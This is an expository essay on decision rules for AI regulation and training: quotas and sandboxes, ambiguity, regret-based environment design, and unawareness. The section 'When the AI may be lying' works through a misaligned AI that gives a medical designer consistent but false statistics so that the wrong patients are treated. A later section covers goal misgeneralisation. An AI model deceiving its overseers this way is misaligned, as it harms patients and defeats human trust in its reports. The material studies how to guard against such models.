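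"Social optimum" also has a narrow meaning here, because Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If a release is irreversible, their rule reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid it. In the example, a regulator with a prior of 0.2 would forbid the release. If such environments are in fact hostile only one time in ten, society loses an expected 3 per user, but the regulator's decision still counts as socially optimal by this measure.

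The result shows that a tax at a constant rate per user fails, but not that a cap is better than every tax. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a tax that confiscates the developer's revenue unless the developer chooses exactly the right number of users has the same effect as the cap.

In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found instead that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the optimum when tests were cheap. The recommendation evidently depends on which problem the modeller prioritises. In the 2026 version, they still say that liability works well if developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce damages. They consider American policy consistent with that view, while the European Union's bans and supervised trials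 are closer to the two-stage rule.

### When the developer learns in private

Under the two-stage rule, everyone sees the test results, but in practice a developer often knows things about its system that it has not published. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do if it knows neither what the developer has learnt nor how well the developer can learn.

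In this model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and regulator start with the same prior. The developer gradually raises the level of the technology, which could mean the size of an AI model or the extent of its deployment, learns along the way, and decides when to stop. It cannot go back, because people cannot unlearn how to build something. At any belief, the developer is willing to go further than the regulator would like, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm.

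Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by how well the regulator would do if the developer learnt in whatever way was worst for the regulator. This is an unusual kind of worst-case Nature because the odds that the technology is harmful are fixed and known, and only the evidence the developer sees is worst-case.

In the release example, suppose both parties put the chance of a hostile environment at 0.2, and the developer would lose 20 there while society would lose 60. With no further evidence, the developer expects to gain 8 - 4 = 4 from release, so a tax of 5 is enough to deter it from releasing.

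Suppose the developer does a private study, which proves in 4% of cases that the environment is hostile and otherwise finds nothing. Finding nothing lowers the chance of a hostile environment from 20% to 16.7%. The developer then expects 5 from release, which just covers the tax, so it goes ahead. But 16.7% is still above the regulator's threshold of 14.3%, and society's expected loss is 1.7. The study therefore leaves the regulator worse off, even though it was honest and informative.

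Koh and Sanguanmoo use "weak optimism" for the case where the developer has become confident enough to continue, but not confident enough for the regulator to agree. They prove that whenever a policy leaves the developer wanting to go further than the regulator, under the worst kind of learning the developer sometimes gets conclusive bad news and otherwise stays weakly optimistic, with its confidence growing just fast enough to keep it going. They consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because the absence of a disaster looks like evidence of safety. In some of their examples, the regulator's possible losses grow without limit as the maximum level of the technology rises.

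### How quotas guard against the worst case

A hard quota is a level the developer may not exceed, whatever it has learnt. In the example, the regulator would not release on its own evidence, so it sets the quota at zero, and no private study can cause a loss.

A tax of 5.71 would also prevent a loss, because the developer would then release only if the chance of a hostile environment was below 14.3%. But this works only if the regulator knows that the developer's loss is 20. If the loss is 10, the developer's expected payoff without any study is 6, so it pays the tax and releases, leaving society with an expected payoff of -4. The quota doesn't depend on the developer's losses. In a 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a limit of this kind gives the best guarantee even if the regulator knows neither what the developer has learnt nor exactly what it wants.

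The quota blocks a release worth 10 even when the developer has proof that the environment is benign. The regulator cannot exempt developers just because they say they are sure, since a weakly optimistic developer would say the same.

Quotas are usually less drastic if the developer can release gradually. Suppose it can release to a share s of users, for a social gain of 10s in a benign environment and a loss of 60s² in a hostile one. Releasing to everyone gives +10 or -60 as before, but a small release is much safer. A regulator who assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to a hostile environment expects a net gain of 8s - 12s². This reaches its maximum of 1.33 at s = 1/3, so the best quota is a third of users. The developer pays nothing extra for expanding up to that share.

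The quota guarantees the regulator 1.33 on average, and no policy can guarantee more, because the developer might learn nothing that the regulator doesn't already know. The regulator gets exactly that average if the developer always goes up to the limit. If the developer stops earlier, it must have seen bad news, and the regulator, who is more cautious, would have wanted to stop too. Early stops can therefore only improve the average. A tax that rose with the number of users would weaken this argument, since the developer might stop to save tax even when the news was good.

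### How a sandbox adapts

In a regulatory sandbox, firms try out new products on a limited scale under supervision. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this as an adaptive quota, which changes as the regulator learns.

Suppose a public test with the usual error rates becomes available once a third of users have the system. If the test raises no flag, the chance of a hostile environment is 5.3%, and the regulator raises the quota to cover everyone. If it raises a flag, the chance is 67%, and the regulator keeps the quota at a third because the developer cannot undo the release. This policy is worth 4.8 - 0.8 = 4, three times as much as the fixed quota. The regulator changes the quota based only on its own evidence, not on the developer's claims.

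In the revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with the best guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never want to change along the way. A developer cannot win easier terms by deliberately stopping early, because a regulator who sees it stop below the limit concludes that the news must be bad and so has no reason to encourage it to continue.

The guarantee covers the developer's learning but not the regulator's. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator knows how reliable its evidence is. If the public test catches only 20% of hostile environments instead of the assumed 80%, the regulator still raises the quota after a clean result, and the policy's value falls from 4 to -2.4.

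### Whether they face the same chance move

Both papers recommend limits on the scale of release, but for rather different situations.

| | Guerreiro and colleagues | Koh and Sanguanmoo |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | Developer more optimistic | Shared |
| New evidence | Public | Developer may see more |
| Release | Reversible | Irreversible |
| Regulator's limit | A test, then everyone or no one | A quota that moves with the regulator's evidence |

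The difference in the first row reflects an old dispute over whether rational people can start from different priors. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with a common prior cannot give an event different probabilities if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. So if a developer and a regulator openly stand by probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 for the same event, and trust each other's honesty and reasoning, they must have started from different priors. Aumann, the best-known defender of the common prior, argued in 1987 that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does.

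Stephen Morris argued in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) that rationality doesn't require people to share a prior. It constrains how they revise their probabilities, but not which probabilities they start with.

Faruk Gul (1998) questioned what the common prior means. Harsanyi's opening lottery never took place, and Gul saw no good reason to require that the players would have agreed at that imaginary stage. Aumann replied that the requirement can be restated in terms of present beliefs.

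Roughly, people's beliefs are inconsistent with a common prior if there is a bet that all of them openly expect to profit from. Suppose the regulator pays the developer 15 if the environment is benign, and the developer pays the regulator 85 if it is hostile. If the developer's prior probability of a hostile environment is 0.1 and the regulator's is 0.2, each expects to gain 5, although the bet only moves money between them. When priors differ, a policy can therefore look good to everyone without creating any value. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the regulator's beliefs, which in effect assumes that the regulator is right.

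The developer and the regulator face the same draw, since only one environment will occur. But a chance move has a single set of probabilities, and parties with different priors need one set each. A modeller can still solve the game by letting each party use its own probabilities, but the different priors change how much the parties can learn from each other. If they share a prior, a confident developer has probably seen reassuring evidence, so a regulator who could observe that confidence should worry less. The regulator can't infer anything about the environment from the developer's confidence if the developer is confident only because it started from a different prior.

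Both sources of disagreement probably matter for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of estimates of extreme AI risks differ by a factor of about 100. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to talk openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, fellow Turing Award winners, consider such fears overblown. These scientists know each other's arguments and can read the same research, so private information is unlikely to explain most of their disagreement. But private information probably still matters, because developers have test results that nobody else has seen.

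The dispute matters less for quotas than for taxes. With only two possible environments, a developer with a prior of 0.1 and a loss of 60 makes the same choices as one with a prior of 0.2 and a loss of about 27, whatever evidence they see. A regulator that can set an effective quota without knowing the developer's losses can therefore also do so without knowing its prior, as long as the developer is keener to release than the regulator. A tax on actual harm, however, corrects a difference in losses but not a difference in priors.

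### Whether a small trial samples the same environment

A regulator who expands a release after a good trial assumes that the trial shows what full release will be like, which is the weakest premise of the two-stage rule. Guerreiro and colleagues build this assumption into their model by setting the harm per user in the trial equal to the long-run harm per user plus a random error that averages zero, so both depend on the same draw.

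If the error averages zero, a trial does not systematically understate harm. But a short trial would tend to understate harms that take time to develop, however many people took part. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves cite an experiment suggesting that relying on a language model to write essays may weaken memory and mental engagement over time.

In their model, the chance of learning something also depends only on how many people take part, not on who they are. But a restricted trial admits only selected people, and few of them will be attackers. Suppose that, with probability r, a trial includes the people who make an environment hostile, and that without them a hostile environment looks just like a benign one. The usual test then flags 0.8r + 0.1(1 - r) of hostile environments. At r = 0.5, this is 45% instead of 80%, and the rule "release only without a flag" is worth 0.6 to the regulator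 instead of 4.8.

If r is below 43%, the regulator should forbid the release even after a clean trial. The developer, whose prior is 0.1, would still want to go ahead, so the trial no longer settles their disagreement. A larger trial with the same kind of participants doesn't help, because it leaves r unchanged. A trial may also be misleading because the environment changes with the scale of the release.

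Guerreiro and colleagues give Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026, as an example of the testing they have in mind. Such a release can reveal a lot about what a system can do, but it is weaker evidence of how people outside the trial would use the system.

Experience with sandboxes in other industries does little to support the premise. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, but Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little empirical evidence that they are good policy. The available studies suggest that participating firms benefit, but don't show how sandboxes have affected regulation more broadly or whether the resulting products help anyone else. Allen also describes these sandboxes as typically giving participating firms guidance and looser rules, whereas the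 regulator in both models uses a sandbox to hold back a firm that wants to go further.

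## When the odds are unknown

So far, each player has assigned a definite probability to the hostile environment, even when the developer and the regulator disagreed about it. A developer with a new kind of AI system may only be able to say that the chance is between 5% and 30%, or it may have no idea. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing in this position, and developers who follow different rules can make different choices even when their payoffs are the same.

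### Risk and ambiguity

The economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure with probabilities. He thought numerical probabilities did not apply when a decision maker had neither past frequencies nor a way to calculate the odds. Many economists doubted that this distinction affected how people behave. Ellsberg replied with a simple example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

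An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When people can win $100 by betting on either red or black, many choose red. Now suppose that yellow wins as well, so that the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Many of the same people switch to "black or yellow". No single probability for black can explain both choices, because the first implies that it is below 1/3 and the second that it is above 1/3. In both cases, these people prefer the bet whose odds are known.

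This distinction does not matter to someone who maximises expected payoff. If the developer in the release example thinks the probability of a hostile environment is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, releasing is still worth 3 on average. But a developer who plans for the higher probability would withhold.

In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, Tao and Xu (2026) model players who meet repeatedly without knowing the odds with which Nature draws their types. Each player can be more cautious about the odds than about the next draw, or the reverse. Everyone sees all the types after each round, so the players gradually learn the odds, and their strategies approach the ones they would use if they had known the odds from the start. A developer that releases one product into one environment sees only one draw, so it can't rely on this kind of learning.

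### A third option

The rules are easier to tell apart if the developer has a third option. Suppose it can make a limited release to a few selected customers, which yields +4 in a benign environment and -8 in a hostile one.

| | Benign | Hostile | Expected payoff at 0.1 | Expected payoff at equal odds | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Worst expected payoff, 0.05 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
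| Full release | +10 | -60 | **3** | -25 | -60 | 60 | -11 |
| Limited release | +4 | -8 | 2.8 | -2 | -8 | **8** | **0.4** |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** | 10 | 0 |

The best figure in each column is in bold. A developer who trusts the 0.1 probability of a hostile environment chooses full release, but the margin is small. At 0.11, limited release is better, with an expected payoff of 2.68 against 2.3 for full release. Full release has the highest expected payoff when the probability is below about 0.103, limited release when it is between 0.103 and 0.333, and withholding when it is higher.

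### Four classic rules

Under the principle of insufficient reason, usually credited to Laplace, a developer with no reason to think one environment more likely than another gives them all the same probability. With two environments, limited release is worth -2, so the developer withholds. But as the study notes *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* point out, the way someone divides up the possibilities is arbitrary. If the developer lists three kinds of benign environment and one hostile kind, the hostile kind gets a probability of 1/4 and limited release is best. If the developer lists nine benign kinds, the hostile kind gets 1/10 and full release is best.

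Abraham Wald's maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Wald adapted it from von Neumann's work on games by treating Nature as the decision maker's opponent. This opponent, the original worst-case Nature, makes the environment hostile after either kind of release, so the developer withholds. The rule's weakness is that possible gains don't count. The developer would still withhold if a full release gained 10 million in a benign environment, or if a limited release lost only 1 in a hostile one.

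Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, in short notes that *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses. The decision maker averages each option's best and worst payoffs, with a weight that reflects how optimistic they are. If the developer puts a weight of 0.9 on the best case, full release scores 3 and limited release 2.8. These equal the expected payoffs when the worse environment has a probability of 0.1, because there are only two environments. With more environments, Hurwicz's rule still uses only the best and worst payoffs, so an option that pays +10 in nine environments and -60 in a tenth gets the same score as one that pays +10 in one environment and -60 in the other nine.

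Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff in an environment and the best payoff available there. In a benign environment the best payoff is 10, so limited release has a regret of 6 and withholding a regret of 10. In a hostile environment the best payoff is 0, so full release has a regret of 60 and limited release a regret of 8. Limited release therefore has the smallest maximum regret, at 8. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend this rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

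Unfortunately, adding an option that the developer would not choose can change the developer's decision. Suppose it could instead spend its budget on a security product that loses 5 in a benign environment and gains 3 in a hostile one. The best payoff in a hostile environment is now 3, so the maximum regret of limited release rises from 8 to 11. Withholding still has a maximum regret of 10, and the new product's is 15. The developer therefore switches from limited release to withholding.

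Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, listed conditions that a reasonable rule of this kind might be expected to meet. None of the four rules meets them all. For example, Savage's rule breaks the condition that adding a new option should not change the ranking of the old ones, and Laplace's breaks the condition that listing the same environment twice should make no difference.

### A range of odds

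All four rules assume that the decision maker knows nothing about the odds, which is rarely true. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for someone who can narrow down the odds. The decision maker considers a set of possible priors, works out each option's expected payoff under the prior least favourable to it, and chooses the option with the highest result.

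This rule accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's example. The probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the worst case for a bet on black is 0, compared with a certain 1/3 for red. The worst case for "red or yellow" is 1/3, compared with a certain 2/3 for "black or yellow".

If the developer believes that the probability of a hostile environment is between 0.05 and 0.3, the least favourable prior for any release is 0.3. Full release is then worth -11 and limited release 0.4, so the developer chooses limited release. The weakness is that the choice in this example depends only on the upper end of the range, which may be as hard to defend as a single probability. If the developer lowers the upper end to 0.1, it chooses full release, and if it raises the upper end to 0.35, it withholds.

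For this developer, though, the case for limited release doesn't depend much on which rule is right. Limited release has an expected payoff 0.2 lower than full release if the true probability is 0.1, and 11.4 higher if it is 0.3. A developer that cannot rule out 0.3 would need to be very sure the probability is 0.1 to prefer full release.

### When the AI may be lying

An AI system may know odds that the decision maker doesn't, but a misaligned one can lie about them. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this problem with both a benevolent and a malevolent Nature.

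A designer has to decide which patients should get a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores -1, and not treating scores 0. The designer knows that 40% of patients need the treatment but not which ones. Treating everyone would score 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2 on average, so without more information the designer treats nobody and scores 0.

The designer can give the AI an extra fact about each patient, such as whether their irregular heartbeats follow a certain pattern. The designer knows how common the pattern is but not how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI does know this, and it reports what share of patients with and without the pattern need treatment. The designer then treats each group whose reported share is at least half. An aligned AI reports the true shares, while a misaligned AI tries to make the designer's payoff as low as possible.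 The misaligned AI's report must still imply that 40% of all patients need treatment, or the designer would catch the lie.

Suppose 40% of patients have the pattern, and these are exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, so the designer treats them all and gets 0.4, the best possible result. A misaligned AI reports that nobody with the pattern needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This matches the true overall rate, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer treats the 60% without the pattern, none of whom need it, and gets -0.6.

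Fudenberg and Liang summarise each choice of data by its best and worst payoffs. In the best case, the AI is aligned and a benevolent Nature makes the new data as useful as possible. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and a malevolent Nature arranges the link between the data and the need for treatment so that lies do the most damage.

### The frontier between best and worst cases

The designer can limit the damage by choosing a rarer pattern. If only 10% of patients have it, a misaligned AI can get those patients treated unnecessarily, but not the other 90%. The designer would treat the other 90% only if the AI reported that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 45% of all patients, more than the 40% known to need it. The worst payoff is therefore -0.1 and the best is 0.1.

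This protection fails once the pattern covers 20% of patients. The other group is then 80% of patients, and half of that is 40%, so the lie is consistent with the figures. The designer then treats 80% of patients. In the worst case, 60% of all patients are treated without needing it and only 20% are treated and need it, so the worst payoff suddenly falls from about -0.2 to -0.4. A pattern that covers 30% has a worst payoff of -0.5 and a best of 0.3. Choosing at random between a pattern covering just under 20% and one covering 40% gives the same best payoff on average, but a worst of only -0.4. The choices that matter are therefore no new data, a pattern covering just under 20% of patients, and one covering 40%.

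| | Share with the pattern | Worst payoff | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | No new data | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | -0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trust | 40% | -0.6 | 0.4 |

On a graph of worst against best payoffs, the lines joining these three points form the efficient frontier, where the designer cannot improve one payoff without lowering the other. Moving from distrust to the hedge raises the best payoff by 0.2 and lowers the worst by 0.2. Moving from the hedge to trust raises the best payoff by another 0.2 but lowers the worst by 0.4.

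The designer chooses a point by putting a weight α on the worst payoff and 1 - α on the best, much as in Hurwicz's rule. In this example, trust is best if α is below 1/3, the hedge is best if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and distrust is best if α is above 1/2. If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, there is no separate hedge point. The frontier is then one straight line, and the designer switches from full trust to full distrust when α passes 1/2.

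Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading α as the probability that the AI is misaligned. But then Nature is malevolent exactly when the AI is misaligned, and it is hard to see why medical facts should depend on an AI's motives. In an appendix, they separate the two by giving Nature its own probability β of being malevolent, for cases where fewer than a third of patients need treatment. An aligned AI then can't help if Nature has made the new data useless. A misaligned AI can't do harm if Nature is benevolent, because it could only get treatment for patients who need it.

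Under these formulas, using the AI is worthwhile if α + β is less than 1. A designer who thinks the AI is 70% likely to be misaligned should still use it if β is 0.2, whereas the original model would rule it out. But β is no easier to estimate than any other unknown probability.

The designer does better if it knows limits on how informative the data can be. It wants data that can prove a patient needs treatment but can't prove that a patient doesn't. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and α is 1/2, so the designer gains nothing on balance from the AI in the original model. Fudenberg and Liang's formulas now give the best choice as a fact that marks about 16% of patients and could show that they all need treatment, but never that fewer than 16% of any group do. The best payoff is then 0.16 and the worst is -0.11.

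### Training for unknown environments

Developers also have to choose a rule when they train an AI system for an environment they can't predict. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, usually in simulated environments. The way of acting it learns is called its policy. Developers training a robot to find its way around buildings, for example, have to decide which buildings to simulate and how often each should appear.

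*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) showed that two common training methods correspond to old decision rules. Developers who generate environments at random follow Laplace's rule of giving unknown possibilities equal odds. Developers who train a second program to generate the environments in which the system scores worst follow Wald's rule of planning for the worst case. In a maze task, however, randomly placed blocks rarely produce anything like a real maze, and the second program tends to wall off the goal completely, which teaches the system nothing.

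Their alternative, PAIRED, approximates Savage's rule. It uses three learning programs: a protagonist, which is the system the developers want to train, an antagonist, which does the same tasks, and a generator, which builds the environments. Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator builds an environment by placing the start, the goal and the obstacles.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
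3. The training program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The antagonist and the generator get this regret as their reward, and the protagonist gets the same number with a minus sign.

The generator gains nothing from an impossible maze, because both players fail and the regret is zero. It does best with a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If faster solutions earn a higher reward, the easiest such maze gives the highest regret, since the antagonist finishes it quickly. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to build harder mazes.

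The generator in effect sets the odds as part of the game. In the release example, a generator that maximises regret against a developer who can randomise would make the environment hostile one time in three. The developer's best reply is a limited release with probability 5/6 and withholding otherwise, for an expected regret of 6.7 in either environment. Dennis and colleagues prove that if PAIRED reaches an equilibrium of this kind, with the antagonist and generator jointly playing a best response to the protagonist, the protagonist's policy minimises the maximum regret, but they don't prove that training will reach such an equilibrium.

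All three training methods did well on easy mazes designed by people. On a difficult one called Labyrinth, systems trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts, those trained with a hostile generator in 10%, and those trained on random mazes in none. On another difficult maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. In a separate test with a simulated hopping robot, the hostile generator learned to apply such strong forces that the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, whereas PAIRED kept the task possible.

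### When regret cannot be reduced

Training to minimize worst-case regret works well if a single policy can do well everywhere, but this may be impossible when the system cannot tell which environment it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at one end of the crossbar and no clue as to which end. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for choosing the wrong end, so guessing gets 0 on average. A system that knew where the goal was would get 1, so a regret of 1 is unavoidable.

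In this example, regret in ordinary mazes is never more than 0.9. A generator that selects for the highest regret will therefore keep producing T-mazes, from which the system has nothing left to learn, instead of ordinary mazes, where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The final policy minimises the maximum regret, but so do many others, including some that are much better at ordinary mazes.

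The proposed solution is to apply the rule repeatedly. Training first finds a policy that minimises the maximum regret over all environments. It then fixes what the system does in any situation that could arise in the environments with the highest regret, sets those environments aside, and minimises the maximum regret over the rest. This repeats until no environments are left. Each round keeps the earlier guarantee and can lower, but not raise, the maximum regret on the remaining environments.

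In one test, the system had to pull the right lever out of 64. The generator could show or hide the answer, and rewards were 10 times larger when it was hidden. A standard regret method trained almost entirely on cases with hidden answers. When the answer was visible, that method then did badly, while the refined method, ReMiDi, was always right. When the answer was hidden, both were right about one time in 64, no better than guessing.

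Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to expose the problem, and they acknowledge that it had not been serious in many earlier benchmarks. They expect it to matter more as methods for measuring regret improve and researchers apply them to more complex environments.

### Rare environments and the wrong goal

The odds chosen for training can also affect which goal a system learns. A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner might learn to go to the cheese or to go to the corner, and its training scores would be nearly the same either way. If the cheese is elsewhere in the mazes it meets after release, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will run there as skilfully as before and ignore the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

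Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare the usual aim of maximising the average score with minimising the maximum regret. They assume that training gets within some small distance of the best possible result, since real training is never perfect. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, training gets within 0.01 of the best average, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.001 below the best score, so it counts as well trained under the usual aim.

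Minimising the maximum regret does rule it out, because the mouse has high regret in any maze with the cheese elsewhere, however rare such mazes are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a system trained to within 0.01 of the lowest possible maximum regret is also within 0.01 of the best possible average score, whatever the odds of the listed environments. The proof assumes the system can see which environment it is in. If it can't, the guarantee is weaker by the amount of regret no policy can avoid. In the release example, where the developer cannot see the draw, that amount is 6.7, so the guarantee would be worth little.

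They tested both approaches in three simple grid worlds. With random training, systems learned the wrong goal in two of the worlds unless about 10% of the training mazes distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the third world, 1% was enough. The regret methods stored environments with high estimated regret and trained on them again, instead of using an antagonist as PAIRED does. The most advanced version also made small changes to these environments and used the best possible score in each to calculate regret. Systems trained this way learned the right goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000.

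Outside such tests, developers rarely know the best possible score. When the same method estimated it from the system's highest score so far, it did worse than random training in the most complex of the three worlds, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. If a system has never done well in an environment, this estimate makes its regret there look small. The methods also need some access to the revealing environments. When none were supplied for training, the systems learned the right goal only if changes to stored environments could create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that developers can reward the right behaviour in these rare cases, which may be difficult when the goal is less obvious than reaching the cheese.

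### Worst-case Nature and real attackers

When Nature is assumed to choose the worst case, the environment is no longer independent of what the decision maker does. Dennis and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any sensible decision rule is equivalent to maximising expected payoff with odds that change with the chosen policy. Under Wald's rule, for example, the odds of a hostile environment are 100% after either kind of release. These odds come entirely from the decision maker's own payoffs, because worst-case Nature has the same payoffs with the signs reversed. They don't reflect a response by anyone in the environment.

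Real attackers have payoffs of their own. Suppose the environment becomes hostile only if a particular attacker strikes, which takes time and equipment that the attacker values at 5. A successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker after a full release but only 3 after a limited one. The attacker therefore strikes only after a full release, so a limited release gives the developer a payoff of 4. A developer who follows Wald's rule withholds and misses this gain.

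That developer would also undervalue its defences. If it could raise the cost of an attack from 5 to 25, the attacker would not strike even after a full release, and the developer would get 10. The same defence is worthless in a model with worst-case Nature, because Nature has no attack cost to raise.

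## When the real environment is not on the list

Every decision rule for unknown odds starts from a list of environments, which in the release example has only two entries, benign and hostile. If customers connect the system to software that makes payments, a use nobody at the developer thought of, the game tree has no branch for what happens.

### Why evidence cannot add a branch

Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's prior by the probability of seeing the evidence there, so a prior of zero stays zero, however strong the evidence.

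Evidence that the real environment is missing from the list can make the developer more confident in the wrong one. Suppose a test gives a strange result that would appear in 1 in 1,000 benign environments and 1 in 100,000 hostile ones. Neither explains the result well, but Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these two probabilities, so the probability of a benign environment rises from 90% to 99.9%. The developer becomes almost certain that releasing is safe when it should be asking what it has overlooked.

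Ambiguity about the odds is a different problem from a missing environment. A developer who considers every probability of a hostile environment from 0.05 to 0.3 has many priors, but each one still divides all the probability between benign and hostile. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because it covers only the environments on the list. With that range of odds, a limited release seemed to be worth at least 0.4 on average, but that guarantee is false if the payment software can turn a limited release into a loss of 100.

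### A catch-all branch

The simplest repair is to add a branch for "anything else". Suppose the developer gives it a probability of 1% and scales the other two down to 0.891 and 0.099. If L is the expected loss from releasing in an unlisted environment, the expected value of releasing is 0.99 × 3 - 0.01 × L, or 2.97 - 0.01L. This is positive only if L is below 297. If the new branch has a probability of 5%, the limit on L falls to 57, and at 0.1% it rises to 2,997.

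The developer therefore needs to estimate a probability and a loss for something it can't describe. It could count how often its earlier releases ran into situations that nobody had listed, but this would be a small sample from different products. The testing method of Li and colleagues puts an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, but only for sessions from the environment already sampled. The loss is even harder to estimate, because a short record probably won't include the worst surprises.

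The developer doesn't always need to estimate the losses in the unlisted environment exactly. Before the catch-all was added, limited release was worth 2.8, only slightly less than full release. With a 1% catch-all, limited release becomes the better choice if full release would lose at least 20 more than limited release in the unlisted environment. Full release loses 52 more in the ordinary hostile environment, so a developer who expects the unlisted environment to be about as bad should prefer limited release.

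Learning from evidence also requires an estimate of how likely that evidence is in an unlisted environment. If the strange test result would appear in 10% of unlisted environments, seeing it raises the probability of the catch-all from 1% to 53%. If it would appear in only 0.1% of them, the probability stays at about 1%. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between 10% and 0.1% without knowing what the unlisted environments are.

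### Players who suspect that something is missing

Harsanyi's method turns ignorance of the game into ignorance of an earlier move, but it assumes that the players know all the possible moves. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, drop this assumption. They replace the single game tree with a complete tree for the modeller and another tree for each view of the game that a player might have. At every position, the model specifies which tree the player about to move believes describes the game.

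In their example, player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If A continues, B can make an obvious move that gives A 0 and B 2, or a less obvious one that gives A 2 and B 3. If A knows about both moves, A can expect B to choose the less obvious one, so A continues and gets 2. If A has never thought of that move, A stops and gets 1. If A knows about it but thinks B is unaware of it with probability p, A's expected payoff from continuing is 2(1 - p), so A should continue only if p is below 1/2.

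An equilibrium in such a game gives each player a separate strategy for every tree they might believe in. Halpern and Rêgo prove that an equilibrium always exists by joining all the trees under a single chance move, which turns them into one ordinary game. The probabilities in this chance move don't matter as long as each tree's is nonzero, because a player who believes in one tree ignores the payoffs in the others.

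Players in this basic version don't know that they are missing anything, so they can't prepare for it. Halpern and Rêgo then add "virtual moves" for players who suspect they are missing something. A player who thinks an opponent may have an option she can't describe puts a virtual move in her game tree and fills in what she expects to follow, which may be only a guess at the payoffs. They compare this to a chess program that looks a certain number of moves ahead and then scores the position. The player's guess may be wrong, and the option may not exist.

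Nature can also have virtual moves, which amount to a catch-all branch. A virtual move for an opponent requires a guess at the opponent's payoff rather than a probability. Suppose the developer suspects that attackers have an unknown technique that would reduce the developer's payoff by 60. If it guesses that attackers would gain anything by using the technique, it expects an attack after every release and withholds the system. If it guesses that they would lose, it expects no such attack.

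Suspecting a gap in the list can also be a reason to wait. Halpern and Rêgo mention that someone may delay a decision because she expects to learn about more options, and a developer might do this while outsiders examine its system. Other people are the most obvious source of missing branches, but they may not want to share what they know. Halpern and Rêgo describe related work by Filiz in which an insurer knows all the contingencies and chooses which to include in a contract with a customer who doesn't know them all. A regulator who relies on a developer's list of possible environments is in the customer's position.

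Sometimes the list is complete, but nobody has worked out everything it implies. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) treats this as another kind of unawareness, like that of chess players who know all the legal moves but not all their consequences. Similarly, a developer may list access to email and payments without noticing what an AI system could do with both.

### Revising the odds after a discovery

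When the developer finds out about the payment software, it can add a branch, but Halpern and Rêgo point out that learning of a new move by Nature doesn't reveal its probability. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for adjusting the other probabilities, which all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one.

In the release example, the odds of a benign environment to a hostile one stay at 9 to 1. If the new environment has probability q, the old ones have probabilities 0.9(1 - q) and 0.1(1 - q). If the developer would lose 200 in the new environment, the expected payoff of releasing is 3(1 - q) - 200q, which is positive only if q is below about 1.5%.

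The rule doesn't supply q. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply the prior either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the developer still has to find out whether q is above or below 1.5%. It could ask a sample of customers what they plan to connect, which is possible only because the environment now has a description.

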